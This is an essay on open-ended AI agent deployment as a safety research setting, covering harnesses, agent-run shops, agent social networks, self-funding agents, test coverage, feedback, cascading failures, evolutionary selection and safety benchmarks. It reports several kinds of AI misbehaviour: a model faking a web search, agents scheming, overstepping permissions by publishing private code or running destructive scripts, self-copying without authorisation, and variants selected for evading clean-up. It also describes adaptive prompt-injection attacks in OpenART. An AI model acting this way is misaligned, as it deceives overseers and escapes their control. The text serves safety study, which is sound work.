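# Open-ended deployment as a research setting for AI safety

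## What open-ended deployment means

Open-ended deployment means running AI agents with no fixed task list and no end date, in conditions that their operators only partly control. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it send messages, edit files, run commands and sometimes spend money. These agents now run shops and populate social networks, and in a few experiments they pay for the computers they run on. Safety researchers still test agents mostly in benchmarks and simulations. Some argue that such tests cannot establish whether an agent is safe once it deals with strangers, markets and other agents.

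Most commercial agents are much more constrained than this. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, found two main patterns among companies consulted in mid-2026: in-house assistants whose output a person or a program can check, and customer-facing agents with a narrow job and strict limits. It found broad, goal-driven agents mainly among consumers, who don't need a risk department's approval to use them.

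### The parts of a deployed agent

A language model on its own takes in text, puts out text and stops. It carries nothing over from one call to the next. The harness is the software that makes an agent out of it, and its core is a loop. The model receives the state of the task and writes out a proposed action; the harness carries the action out, say by searching the web or running a command, and feeds the result back to the model as new text; then the cycle repeats. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the formula that spread among engineers early that year: an agent is a model plus a harness, and the harness is everything except the model. (Reid and colleagues cut more finely and call the tools and memory modules a "scaffold". The broad usage at least leaves nothing out.)

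Definitions differ on what a harness must contain. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) requires at least a loop, tools to act with and memory to carry state across calls. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) treats long-term memory as optional and requires a loop, tools, some management of what enters the model's context window (the limited stretch of text a model can process at once), and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Such a control could be a spending cap or a routine that checks whether a file the model reports having written exists.

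That last condition makes an agent's safety depend partly on things outside the model. *OpenART* (2026), a test arena with more than 10,000 scenarios, found that how developers had built an agent explained differences in safety that the underlying model did not. So when a company tests its model, it isn't testing the agents other people will build on it.

An agent that runs for weeks also needs persistent memory and periodic wake-ups. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source harness that anyone can install on a home computer, keeps text files and a small database on the user's machine and loads pieces of them back as context. Without this memory, the agent would start each wake-up from nothing. The wake-ups, which OpenClaw's documentation calls heartbeats, let the agent act without waiting for a message. By default, the harness starts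 a turn every 30 minutes. Hermes, a rival harness, has the same feature, and Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* gives the example of a standing instruction to check on a piece of software every ten minutes.

The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running and can change or stop it. Often this is someone other than the model's maker. An OpenClaw operator writes plain text files that describe the agent's persona, goals and rules, which raises the question of how far the agent's conduct is the operator's. Two studies of Moltbook, a social network for agents, give answers that look opposed. *When Agents Talk* (2026) likens the agents to programmable personas, because their operators settle in advance what they believe and which topics they take up. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) counts most of the agents as fully autonomous and estimates that 15–20%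 of active posters had some human steering. I don't think

 the two really conflict. The first study counts instructions that a person wrote beforehand, the second counts interventions along the way, and its estimate rests on posting patterns and on what profiles disclose. Anyone who wants to explain a piece of bad behaviour needs both, and the configuration files sit on private machines that, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), Moltbook cannot read.

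### Closed tests and real shops

A closed test is a benchmark or simulation in which the researcher fixes the situations, participants and rules. It can be quite realistic. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) gives agents a real command line, file system and web browser inside a sealed container with local copies of websites. Simulated characters with their own goals play the other people in each task. Sealing the container prevents a misbehaving agent from posting anything harmful to a live site, but it also means that the agent encounters only what the researchers, or programs they chose, provide.

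The company Andon Labs has worked on both sides of this line with nearly the same task. Its Vending-Bench is a simulated vending-machine business. In *Project Vend*, it then worked with Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, to put a Claude agent in charge of a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose stock, set prices and answered its customers, Anthropic employees, over the office chat system. Nobody had scripted the customers' requests. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, orders for metal objects followed, and the agent sold many of them below cost.

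Yet the shop was less open than it sounds, because in the first phase the agent's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Deployments can be partly real, so it helps to ask which parts of a deployment are real.

### Three kinds of openness

A deployment is open-ended if it has no fixed task list or end date and at least one of its environment, population and substrate is open. An open environment is one the researcher does not script, such as live services, markets, strangers and attackers. An open population of agents can gain, lose or copy members, and its members have different makers and operators. An open substrate is computing, hosting, accounts and money that an agent can obtain without the permission of one controlling provider.

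| Case | Environment | Population | Substrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark | closed | closed | closed |
| Shop run by an agent | open | closed | closed |
| Social network of agents | open | open | mostly closed |
| Agent that rents its own computing | open | partly open | open |

SWE-bench, which Macedo calls the reference evaluation for coding agents, is a plain example of the first row. It runs an agent on standard tasks and collects the results. (Confusingly, its makers also call their test software a harness, but that software grades the agent's work, whereas an agent harness acts while the work goes on.)

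The shop stayed closed in two respects even as it grew. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, when the shop had branches in three cities, a second agent as manager and a third to design merchandise. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also got their own installation to attack. But the same operators had installed all three agents, and the manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper had no payment interface, so it had to go through a person for every purchase. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Andon Labs has since opened a full retail shop, Andon Market, where an agent handles hiring, stock and pricing while human attendants greet customers and fill shelves. This widens the environment a great deal but leaves the other two columns much as they were.

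Moltbook opened in January 2026. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents there. The agents run on Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that an agent registers with a single call to the site's server, and a human then vouches for it by email and a post on X. From then on, the agent fetches a file of instructions from the site every 30 minutes and carries them out, so a server run by a stranger influences what it does. No single company could switch off all the agents, but each one depends on computing that its owner arranged and can withdraw, and doesn't need to find its own server.

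A large population of agents is not necessarily open. *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Meta plans to connect billions of its Muse agents with one another. These agents would serve billions of different people, but one company would make all the agents, and a fault in their shared design could appear in all of them at once.

The clearest case for the last row is Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue cryptocurrency tokens and use the proceeds to pay for their own computing. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes how successful agents could also launch mutated offspring. The population is only partly open, because every member descends from one original on one platform. An agent's surroundings can be open without its substrate being open. The six agents released onto the internet in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and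 colleagues, 2026), for example, relied on people for accounts and money, and those people could halt them.

The table has gaps that someone could fill. For example, a university could run a sealed tournament that accepted agents from any maker at any time, which would combine an open population with a closed environment and a closed substrate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* asks for something similar: reproducible test worlds in which populations of advanced agents interact over long periods with realistic tools and economic constraints.

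The columns differ in who can step in. An operator whose agent meets hostile strangers can still shut the agent down. In an open population, the operator can shut down only its own agent, and the others keep running. On an open substrate, there may be nobody who can shut the agents down. Reid and colleagues capture much of this with three tiers of governance, in which one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share agreed rules, or no central authority exists. But their tiers form a single scale built for dealings between agents, and it puts little weight on dealings with people. The office shop would sit on the lowest tier because it has one set of operators, even if its customers tried hard to cheat it.

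### Other meanings of "open-ended"

The term comes from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software and other artificial media. Two classic systems, Tierra and Avida, held populations of small programs that copied themselves with mutations and competed inside a closed computer world. At first new kinds of programs evolved, including parasites and then parasites of the parasites, but eventually new kinds stopped appearing. Hu and Rong attribute this to fixed rules and static surroundings, which left the programs with nothing new to adapt to once they had adapted to their world and to each other. Some researchers concluded that evolution without end needs an open environment, as life on Earth needs a steady supply of sunlight.

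That inference is less certain than the observation behind it, because Tierra and Avida were very simple as well as closed, and we can't tell which property made them stall. A much richer closed world might have kept going for longer. The open alternative hasn't succeeded so far either. Spore.fun lasted five generations and, as Hu and Rong acknowledge, did not produce open-ended evolution.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) traces how machine-learning researchers adopted the idea, which they later defined formally. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if the things it produces are both novel and learnable to some observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the item that appears at time T after seeing every item up to time t, and let E be the average over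 chance.

- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t there is a later time T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning at t will always meet something harder to predict further on.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. A longer look at the past always improves the prediction.

A television that shows random static fails the first condition, because nothing new appears once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails the second, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, satisfies both for a human observer, since during training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could then learn from. Hughes and colleagues also allow for open-endedness that runs out. Their example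 is AdA, an agent that learned games in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to limits in both the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

This sense of the term has no necessary connection with deployment. AlphaGo was open-ended in this sense, even though it played a board game with fixed rules. A shop agent that sold the same snacks for three years would be an open-ended deployment, but Hughes and colleagues' observer would learn almost nothing from it after the first month. *OpenART* adds to the confusion by describing change as "open-ended" in a test arena where the researchers hold the tasks and safety rules fixed.

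Open-world evaluation also differs from open-ended deployment. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for long, real-world tasks that researchers give to an agent a few times and judge mainly by reading its logs closely. Its purpose is to study agents, and it normally stops when the task is done. The definition is loose. It includes an agent playing Pokémon in a sandbox, because the run was long and people studied it closely, but it does not automatically include a deployment that found security flaws in the Firefox browser, because the main purpose there was to fix the browser.

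### A strong claim and a weak one

The case for studying agents in deployment can rest on a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that closed tests miss things and need to be supplemented. The strong claim is that no closed test, however large or realistic, can show by itself that an agent is safe for open-ended deployment, so some of the evidence has to come from deployed agents.

Kapoor and colleagues explicitly make the weak claim, though they apply it more to capability than to safety. They want open-world evaluations used alongside benchmarks. But the same paper also refers to capabilities that automated benchmarks "structurally cannot reach", which is closer to the strong claim. Anthropic's remark that simulations "only get you so far" is consistent with either claim.

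The weak claim needs only evidence that deployments reveal failures that existing tests missed. The strong claim needs a reason why better tests would not find such failures too, and *OpenART* is some evidence that they might. It found, in a controlled arena, that the unsafe effects of an agent's actions can stay hidden over long stretches of interaction, which one might have expected only a deployment to reveal. A defender of the strong claim can reply that the researchers still chose the tasks and the safety rules, while live attackers and markets are not limited to those choices.

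If only the weak claim holds, a developer can do most of the safety work in closed tests, then release the agent and keep watching it. If the strong claim holds, tests alone can never justify a release. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a position paper about systems that keep evolving beyond their original design, calls for researchers to deal with the risks before large-scale deployment. Under the strong claim, they can do that only through smaller deployments, which expose people to some of the same risks.

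## Why results from closed tests may not carry over

The strong claim could be true for four reasons: tests leave out some situations, agents change the situations they later meet, failures spread from one agent to another, and some agents leave more copies than others. Each can be written as a short formula, and putting numbers into it shows how large the effect must be before the failure rate measured in tests is a poor predictor of the rate in deployment.

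### Untested situations

Let s be a kind of situation, p(s) the share of an agent's use that falls into it, and f(s) how often the agent fails there. The overall failure rate is

F = Σ p(s) f(s),

with the sum running over all situations. Suppose a company's tests cover 99.9% of what its agent will do, and the agent fails in 0.01% of those cases. In the other 0.1%, which nobody tested, it fails 20% of the time. Then

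F = 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03%, three times the rate the company measured. Two thirds of the failures come from one thousandth of the use.

The 20% is a guess. If the company knows nothing about the untested situations, the agent could fail in none of them or all of them, so F could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.11%. More runs in the situations already tested don't narrow that range. To promise fewer than one failure in 100,000, the company must either get the untested share below one in 100,000 or have some other reason to think the agent behaves well in untested situations. It often has such a reason, because most untested situations resemble tested ones, but the argument still applies to those that don't.

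Getting the shares wrong can do as much damage as leaving a situation out. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read a chemical's official hazard statements off a web page. The smallest model made no errors in 20 runs on substances with one statement, but failed in 30 of 70 runs on substances with several. If 80% of requests concern the harder substances, as the study assumed, that model fails about 34% of the time. If only 20% do, it fails less than 9% of the time, with exactly the same test results. (The study used only nine substances, so these figures illustrate the formula better than they measure the model.)

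The failure rate f(s) can also differ between testing and deployment, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that test results could then fail to predict behaviour in deployment, but it attributes this problem to cues that exist only in the test environment. If something in the task itself leads the model to reason that it is in a test, the same task will probably have the same effect in deployment, so the result should still carry over.

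### How far tests can widen

An obvious response is to widen the tests, which OpenAI has done on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They cut each sampled conversation off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the researchers later compared those counts with the model's behaviour after release. This method takes p(s) from actual use instead of from situations that researchers imagine. It also removes most of the cues that a conversation is a test. A detector model classified at least 98.9% of the trajectories from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share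 of the replayed ones.

When a behaviour became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were on average no more accurate than assuming that every behaviour would stay as common as before, partly because many did. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live service, which engineers can fix.

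Better engineering won't help as much with very rare failures. If a catastrophe happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Old conversations also contain only the situations people brought to the old model, so they may never test an ability that only the new model has.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots, because each action changes files and services that the next action depends on. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using a saved copy of the code and records of past tool calls. A judge model that saw one real and one simulated ending took the simulated one for real 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. But these were coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, for which the company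 had the full state of the code, and no comparable record exists for a market or a hostile stranger.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take another approach to rare failures. Even a question that a model almost always refuses to answer has a small probability of drawing out a harmful answer, and the researchers can measure that probability without waiting for the answer to appear. They found that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of questions grows. This let them use 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were accurate to within a factor of ten. However, the method assumes that the test questions and the real ones come from the same distribution, so it can't forecast failures in new kinds of situations.

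On coverage alone, the strong claim looks weak, because developers can greatly reduce the untested share and extrapolate to some of the rest. But replay needs conversations from an earlier deployment, so the best closed test of this kind already depends on evidence from the field.

The artificial-life argument drawn from Tierra and Avida is broader because it implies that no closed world can supply enough novelty. Hu and Rong make the argument in terms of entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Entropy tends to increase in an isolated system, whereas an open system can stay complex by taking in energy and information and releasing entropy.

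The entropy argument is only an analogy, and it is wrong about software if taken literally. The computers that ran Tierra drew electricity and gave off heat, so they were physically open systems. Only their rules and data were closed, and the second law of thermodynamics doesn't limit how much novelty fixed rules can produce. AlphaGo, for example, found novel moves in a game whose rules fit on a page. Researchers can also add outside data to a closed test, as they do when they replay last month's conversations.

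### Agents that change what they meet

The coverage formula treats p(s) as fixed, but an agent's actions affect which situations come next. Researchers study this as performative prediction, a framework that *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) credits to Perdomo and colleagues (2020). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of credit scoring. Once a lender automates its decisions, customers rearrange their finances to suit the model, and the model stops working.

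Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once someone deploys a model θ. The model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z, θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ(Z, θ) is the loss the model incurs on case Z. The model appears in two places, because it determines both how well each case goes and which cases turn up. A closed test measures the first effect and holds the second still.

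Suppose 1% of a shop agent's customers haggle. The agent sells below cost in 10% of those conversations and makes a serious error in 0.01% of the others, so its overall failure rate is 0.11%. Then word spreads that the agent gives discounts easily, and the share of customers who haggle rises to 20%. The failure rate rises to 2%, about 18 times as high, although the agent hasn't changed. The surge in demand for metal objects at Anthropic's office shop was a mild version of this.

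Some of the change in an agent's surroundings would have happened anyway. Lee and Zrnic therefore split the distribution at time t into two parts:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ.

Here Pₜ is the part the model does not influence, and αₜ is its share. If half of the shop's customers never hear the gossip and still haggle at the old rate of 1%, the overall share of hagglers is 10.5% and the failure rate is about 1.1%.

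An operator can keep retraining the agent on whatever it now encounters, and under certain conditions this process converges. Lee and Zrnic prove that each round multiplies the distance to a "stable" model by at most (1 − α)εβ/μ. Here α is the share of the data that doesn't respond to the model and stays constant, ε measures how strongly the model moves its surroundings, β how sensitive the training signal is to the data, and μ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If εβ/μ is 1.25 and all the data respond to the model, the factor is 1.25 and the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. If 40% of the data stay constant, the factor is 0.75, and after ten rounds at most 6% of the distance remains.

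A stable model is the best one for the conditions it has created, but a different model might have led to better conditions. A stricter shopkeeper, for example, might never have attracted the hagglers. The proofs also assume smooth, bowl-shaped losses, which large neural networks don't have, so they don't establish whether retraining a real agent will converge.

Williams and colleagues measured the effect for chatbots by having GPT-5.4 answer conversations from GPT-5.2's time as well as conversations from its own. The change in conversations, whatever its cause, would by itself have put their worst forecast off by a factor of only about 2.5. Feedback therefore seems modest when one chatbot replaces a similar one. This gives little reassurance about an agent that handles money, because a trader who discovers a flaw in its behavior can profit until somebody fixes it, whereas a chatbot user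 usually gains little from such a discovery.

A closed test could include simulated customers who gossip, but its builder would still have to guess how people respond to this particular agent, because the only data available before release are about how people respond to other agents. The methods that Lee and Zrnic analyse for finding the best model, rather than just a stable one, involve deploying slightly altered models and measuring what changes. Of the four arguments, feedback best supports the strong claim, because the missing information is about other people's reactions rather than the agent itself.

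### Failures that spread

Testing agents one at a time also leaves out how they affect each other. A population of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 pairs and more than 287 million groups of three, which is too many to test. Grouping agents by model and harness reduces the number of tests. If the 1,200 agents come from 12 combinations of model and harness, there are only 78 kinds of pair, and a tester could try them all. The agents' memories and instructions are harder to group because they differ from one agent to the next and change over weeks.

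What passes between the agents matters more than the number of pairs. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure triggers, like the reproduction number of a disease. One initial failure leads to R more, then R², and so on. For R below 1 the expected total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

If each failure causes R further failures on average, the expected total, counting the first failure, is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 20 when R is 0.95. When R is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite, though real outbreaks still end because many die out by chance and the rest run out of agents. Tests of single agents estimate how often the first failure happens, but they don't measure how many more follow. When R is near 1, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the estimated total.

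Getting R below 1 isn't always enough to keep the number of failures low. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves several results about agents that create successors, and the same arithmetic applies to failures that spread. Suppose R is 0.9, so every chain of failures dies out eventually, but five new chains start in each round. The number of failures per round then climbs to 50 and stays there. If more new chains start each round because the healthy population is growing, the number of failures keeps rising too.

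Cadotte also shows that two groups can each be safe alone but unsafe together. For example, each failure might trigger an average of 0.8 further failures in its own group and 0.4 in the other. In a test of either group alone, R would be 0.8 and failures would die out. When the groups interact, each failure triggers 1.2 more, so failures multiply.

Even switching between two effective controls can backfire. Suppose one rule lets each type A agent produce two type B agents and stops type B from reproducing, while a second rule does the reverse. Either rule alone wipes out the population within two generations. But if the population starts as all type A and the rules alternate, beginning with the first, it doubles every generation. These results are theorems and constructed examples. They show that a whole system can fail even when its parts pass their tests, but not how often real agents behave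 this way.

Adding agents can also reduce failures if the agents check each other. In the harder half of the chemical task, the three models that Tunctürk and colleagues tested failed in 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs. A majority vote among them failed in 1 of 70. Voting protected well against the worst model but didn't beat the best one. The benefit depends on the models failing for different reasons. If three agents each fail 1% of the time, independently, the majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. If half of each agent's failures come from a shared cause, such as a common prompt or the same misleading web page, the majority will be wrong about 0.5% of the time, or about 17 times as often.

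Closed tests can still measure R. A researcher can put agents in a sealed environment, plant a failure and count the failures that follow. But the result depends on the particular mix of agents, much as the spread of a disease depends on how many people are immune. In an open population, the mix changes whenever operators add or withdraw agents, so somebody has to keep measuring. Continuous monitoring after release might be enough, without field experiments beforehand.

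### Selection among copies

If agents copy themselves, the mix can also change without anyone joining from outside. Evolutionary biologists describe this with the Price equation. Let z be some trait of an agent, w the number of copies it leaves, and z̄ and w̄ the population averages. From one generation to the next,

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The covariance term represents selection, which raises the average if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term represents transmission, meaning any difference between parents and their copies.

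Suppose 1% of agents have a trait that leads to 10% more copies, and the copies are exact. The covariance between having the trait and the number of copies is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.00099, so the trait's share rises from 1% to about 1.1% after one generation. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the trait reaches half the population after ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 generations.

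Suppose the carriers fail in 5% of tasks and everyone else in 0.1%. The average failure rate starts at 0.15% and reaches 2.55%, 17 times as high, when carriers make up half the population, even though no individual agent has become less safe. Cadotte makes the general point that selection can push a population above a certified limit while every agent's own rate stays fixed.

Even with the 10% advantage assumed in this calculation, the trait could stay rare or disappear. After five generations, the most Spore.fun reached, it would have spread to only 1.6% of the population. In a population of 100, the initial 1% is a single agent, and in a standard model of random copying its line would die out by chance about four times in five. The transmission term can also work in the developer's favour. If a patch removes the trait from 10% of the carriers' copies in every generation, it cancels their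 advantage (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99) and the trait slowly disappears.

### Breeders and ecosystems

It therefore matters who controls the copying. In the abstract of their 2026 *PNAS* paper, reprinted by The Living Library, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

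The evidence for that last point comes from closed experiments. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) describes a digital world that started with one hand-designed program, which copied others with occasional errors. Short parasitic programs, which took less time to copy, appeared almost immediately. So a closed experiment can show what uncontrolled selection tends to favour, though not which traits a particular market will favour.

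According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the *PNAS* paper, imperfect control makes things worse because it selects for whatever escapes it. For example, if each clean-up removes 90% of ordinary rogue agents but only half of an evasive variant, the ratio of evasive to ordinary agents rises fivefold each time. If the survivors rebuild their numbers between clean-ups, a variant that starts at 1% of the population makes up more than half of it after three rounds.

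In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts the danger but thinks it is far off because today's AI is thoroughly domesticated. Müller and his co-authors had pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that humans choose the coding benchmarks that determine which agents become parents. Müller and his co-authors had also argued that hobbyists, platforms and criminals all select AI systems for their own ends. Boudry considers this breeding too, much like the selection by thousands of people that shaped dog breeds.

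Boudry has the stronger argument on whether AI will evolve a drive to dominate, which is the question he addresses, but that argument is less useful for judging whether a test result still holds. The Price equation gives the same answer whether selection is blind or deliberate. If users keep copying the agents that attract the most attention, and those agents also fail more often, the average failure rate rises.

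Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeders can make mistakes, because they can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, which limits their chances of catching rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. But dog breeders never had to rule out a fault that appears once in ten million encounters, so this part of the dispute depends on whether testing covers enough cases to reveal rare failures.

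The best objection to the selection argument is that most deployed agents don't evolve. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists five things to check for: agents that can create new instances, changes that later versions inherit, a source of variation, selection pressure, and access to the outside world. An OpenClaw agent has persistent files and access to the outside world, but in ordinary use it doesn't launch successors that inherit those files. Even Müller and colleagues, who cite experiments in which models copied themselves without authorisation, say this copying is not yet a result of evolution.

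But an agent can drift from its test results even without any copying. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, call an agent self-evolving if it changes itself in pursuit of some goal, keeps the changes between sessions, and decides on them without a person approving each one. An ordinary chatbot meets none of these conditions, but some existing agents that curate their own memories meet all three. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want deployed agents to revise their own tools and notes, with a gate that accepts only revisions that pass a set of checks. This would bring closed testing into deployment, but in their design the agent's updating process can also edit the checks.

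## Controlled experiments: benchmarks and simulated agent populations

Most agent-safety benchmarks test agents in closed environments. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) reviewed 40 that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026. In 34, the agent works in a sandbox, where its actions can't affect anything real. Four more run real software inside sealed containers, one uses a language model to make up the tools' responses, and one uses live systems. Most also restrict what the agent can do. Twenty-six give it a fixed set of tools, and only six let it plan with persistent memory.

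Nine of the benchmarks deal mainly with risks from groups of agents, more than deal with any other risk. All nine use sandboxes and fixed tools, and Li and colleagues found none that tests how failures cascade between agents in production use. Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure only whether the agent behaved safely and not whether it got anything done, so an agent that refused every request could do very well on them.

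Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four of these benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks agreed on how to rank them. If the benchmarks all measured a single property called safety, a model that did well on one would tend to do well on the others. AgentHarm tests agents with harmful user requests, such as asking for help with fraud. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in the emails, web pages and other data that the agent reads (prompt injection). ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target that creates an incentive to break legal or ethical rules. Li and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same average rank. They got 0.10 (p = 0.94), while four random rankings would give 0.25 on average.

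The four benchmarks can rank models differently without any of them being wrong, because refusing a criminal's request and ignoring an instruction hidden in a web page are different skills, and training can improve one without the other. With only twelve models, a weak correlation between the benchmarks could also have gone undetected. But a company can't assume that the safest model on one benchmark will be the safest on another, even when both are closed tests. Anyone who wants to use a benchmark to predict how a model will behave in deployment first has to show that the benchmark resembles the deployment.

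Realism also seems to matter. Li and colleagues report that agents behave unsafely more often in more realistic benchmarks than in less realistic ones that test similar risks. Those benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, so realism may not be the cause. Small details can have large effects. In one benchmark they describe, which tests for scheming (an agent covertly pursuing its own goals), removing a single tool cut the rate from 59% to 3%.

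Many benchmarks also don't state what counts as safe. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks and found that 61% set out no safety or security requirements. Another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything unsafe.

Ordinary software can often enforce a precise requirement. In three benchmarks that Hong and colleagues examined closely, a program could enforce 74% of the requirements, usually with a simple check before a tool runs. For example, one rule forbids an airline's agent to cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken. An agent that knows this rule only from its prompt can break it, but a booking system that rejects such cancellations will stop the agent every time. This bears on the strong claim because the check works just as well when the customer is a stranger with a persuasive story, and a code review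 can establish that without a field trial. The remaining requirements, and any that nobody thought to write down, still depend on how the agent behaves.

### Real tools and adaptive attackers

Researchers can make a closed test much more realistic than the typical sandbox. *OpenAgentSafety* puts agents in a sealed imitation of an office with real software and tests them on 356 tasks. The researchers wrote 80 of these by hand, had GPT-4o generate variations with different social settings, and checked the results themselves. In one task, a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code repository public, and multiple models did so. In another, the agent receives a script that deletes files, and most models ran it without reading it.

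The seven models behaved unsafely in 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 73% (o3-mini) of the runs in which they reached the hazard. Between 35% and 49% of runs didn't reach it, usually because the agent couldn't log in or navigate a website. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in about 30% of all runs, but some of the others were safe only because it failed before reaching the hazard. A more capable model with the same judgement would reach the hazard more often and do more damage.

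Agents could behave unsafely more often on harmless requests than on malicious ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 30% of tasks where the user had a malicious aim, but in 86% of tasks where the user meant no harm and the risk came from how the agent did the work. In one task of the second kind, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a program's code because that was an easy way to finish. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much in these cases, because the request itself is harmless.

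The reported rates are probably too low. They rely on a language model as grader, and when two experts judged a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs, they found 72% unsafe, compared with the grader's 36%. The grader often missed unsafe acts that the agent carried out without mentioning them. It also classified too many runs as early failures. The 36-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the seven models, so a better grader might well change their order.

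The office tasks stay the same from one run to the next, while a real attacker would adapt. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenART Arena*, built that in. Each of their scenarios combines a harmless job, the files and tools needed to do it, and a hidden "safety contract" that defines which outcomes count as unsafe. A typical job takes 97 tool calls. The test then proceeds in rounds:

1. The agent does the job, and a program scores the outcome against the contract.
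2. An automated attacker sees the score and changes something that the agent will encounter in the next round, such as a file, a tool or an entry in its memory.
3. The agent tries the same job again in the altered surroundings.

The attacker can't change the job, the contract or the model. It plans its changes in chains, where each change creates the conditions for the next, and it favours the kinds of chain that have worked before.

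Across 75 combinations of 15 agents and five models, these attacks succeeded 85% of the time. An attacker that could change only the agent's instructions trailed by 2–3% in simple scenarios and by about 17% in the most complex ones. The case studies include failures by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the problem also affects models newer than those in *OpenAgentSafety*.

The 85% measures how well agents hold up against a persistent attacker, not the failure rate an ordinary user would see. The attacker has several tries and aims for the best score among them, so modest weaknesses add up. For example, an attack that works 17% of the time has about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

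The attacker that Chen and colleagues built can find situations nobody thought of. But it scores only when the agent breaks the contract, so it would not score for finding a kind of damage that the contract doesn't cover.

### Five towns, four models

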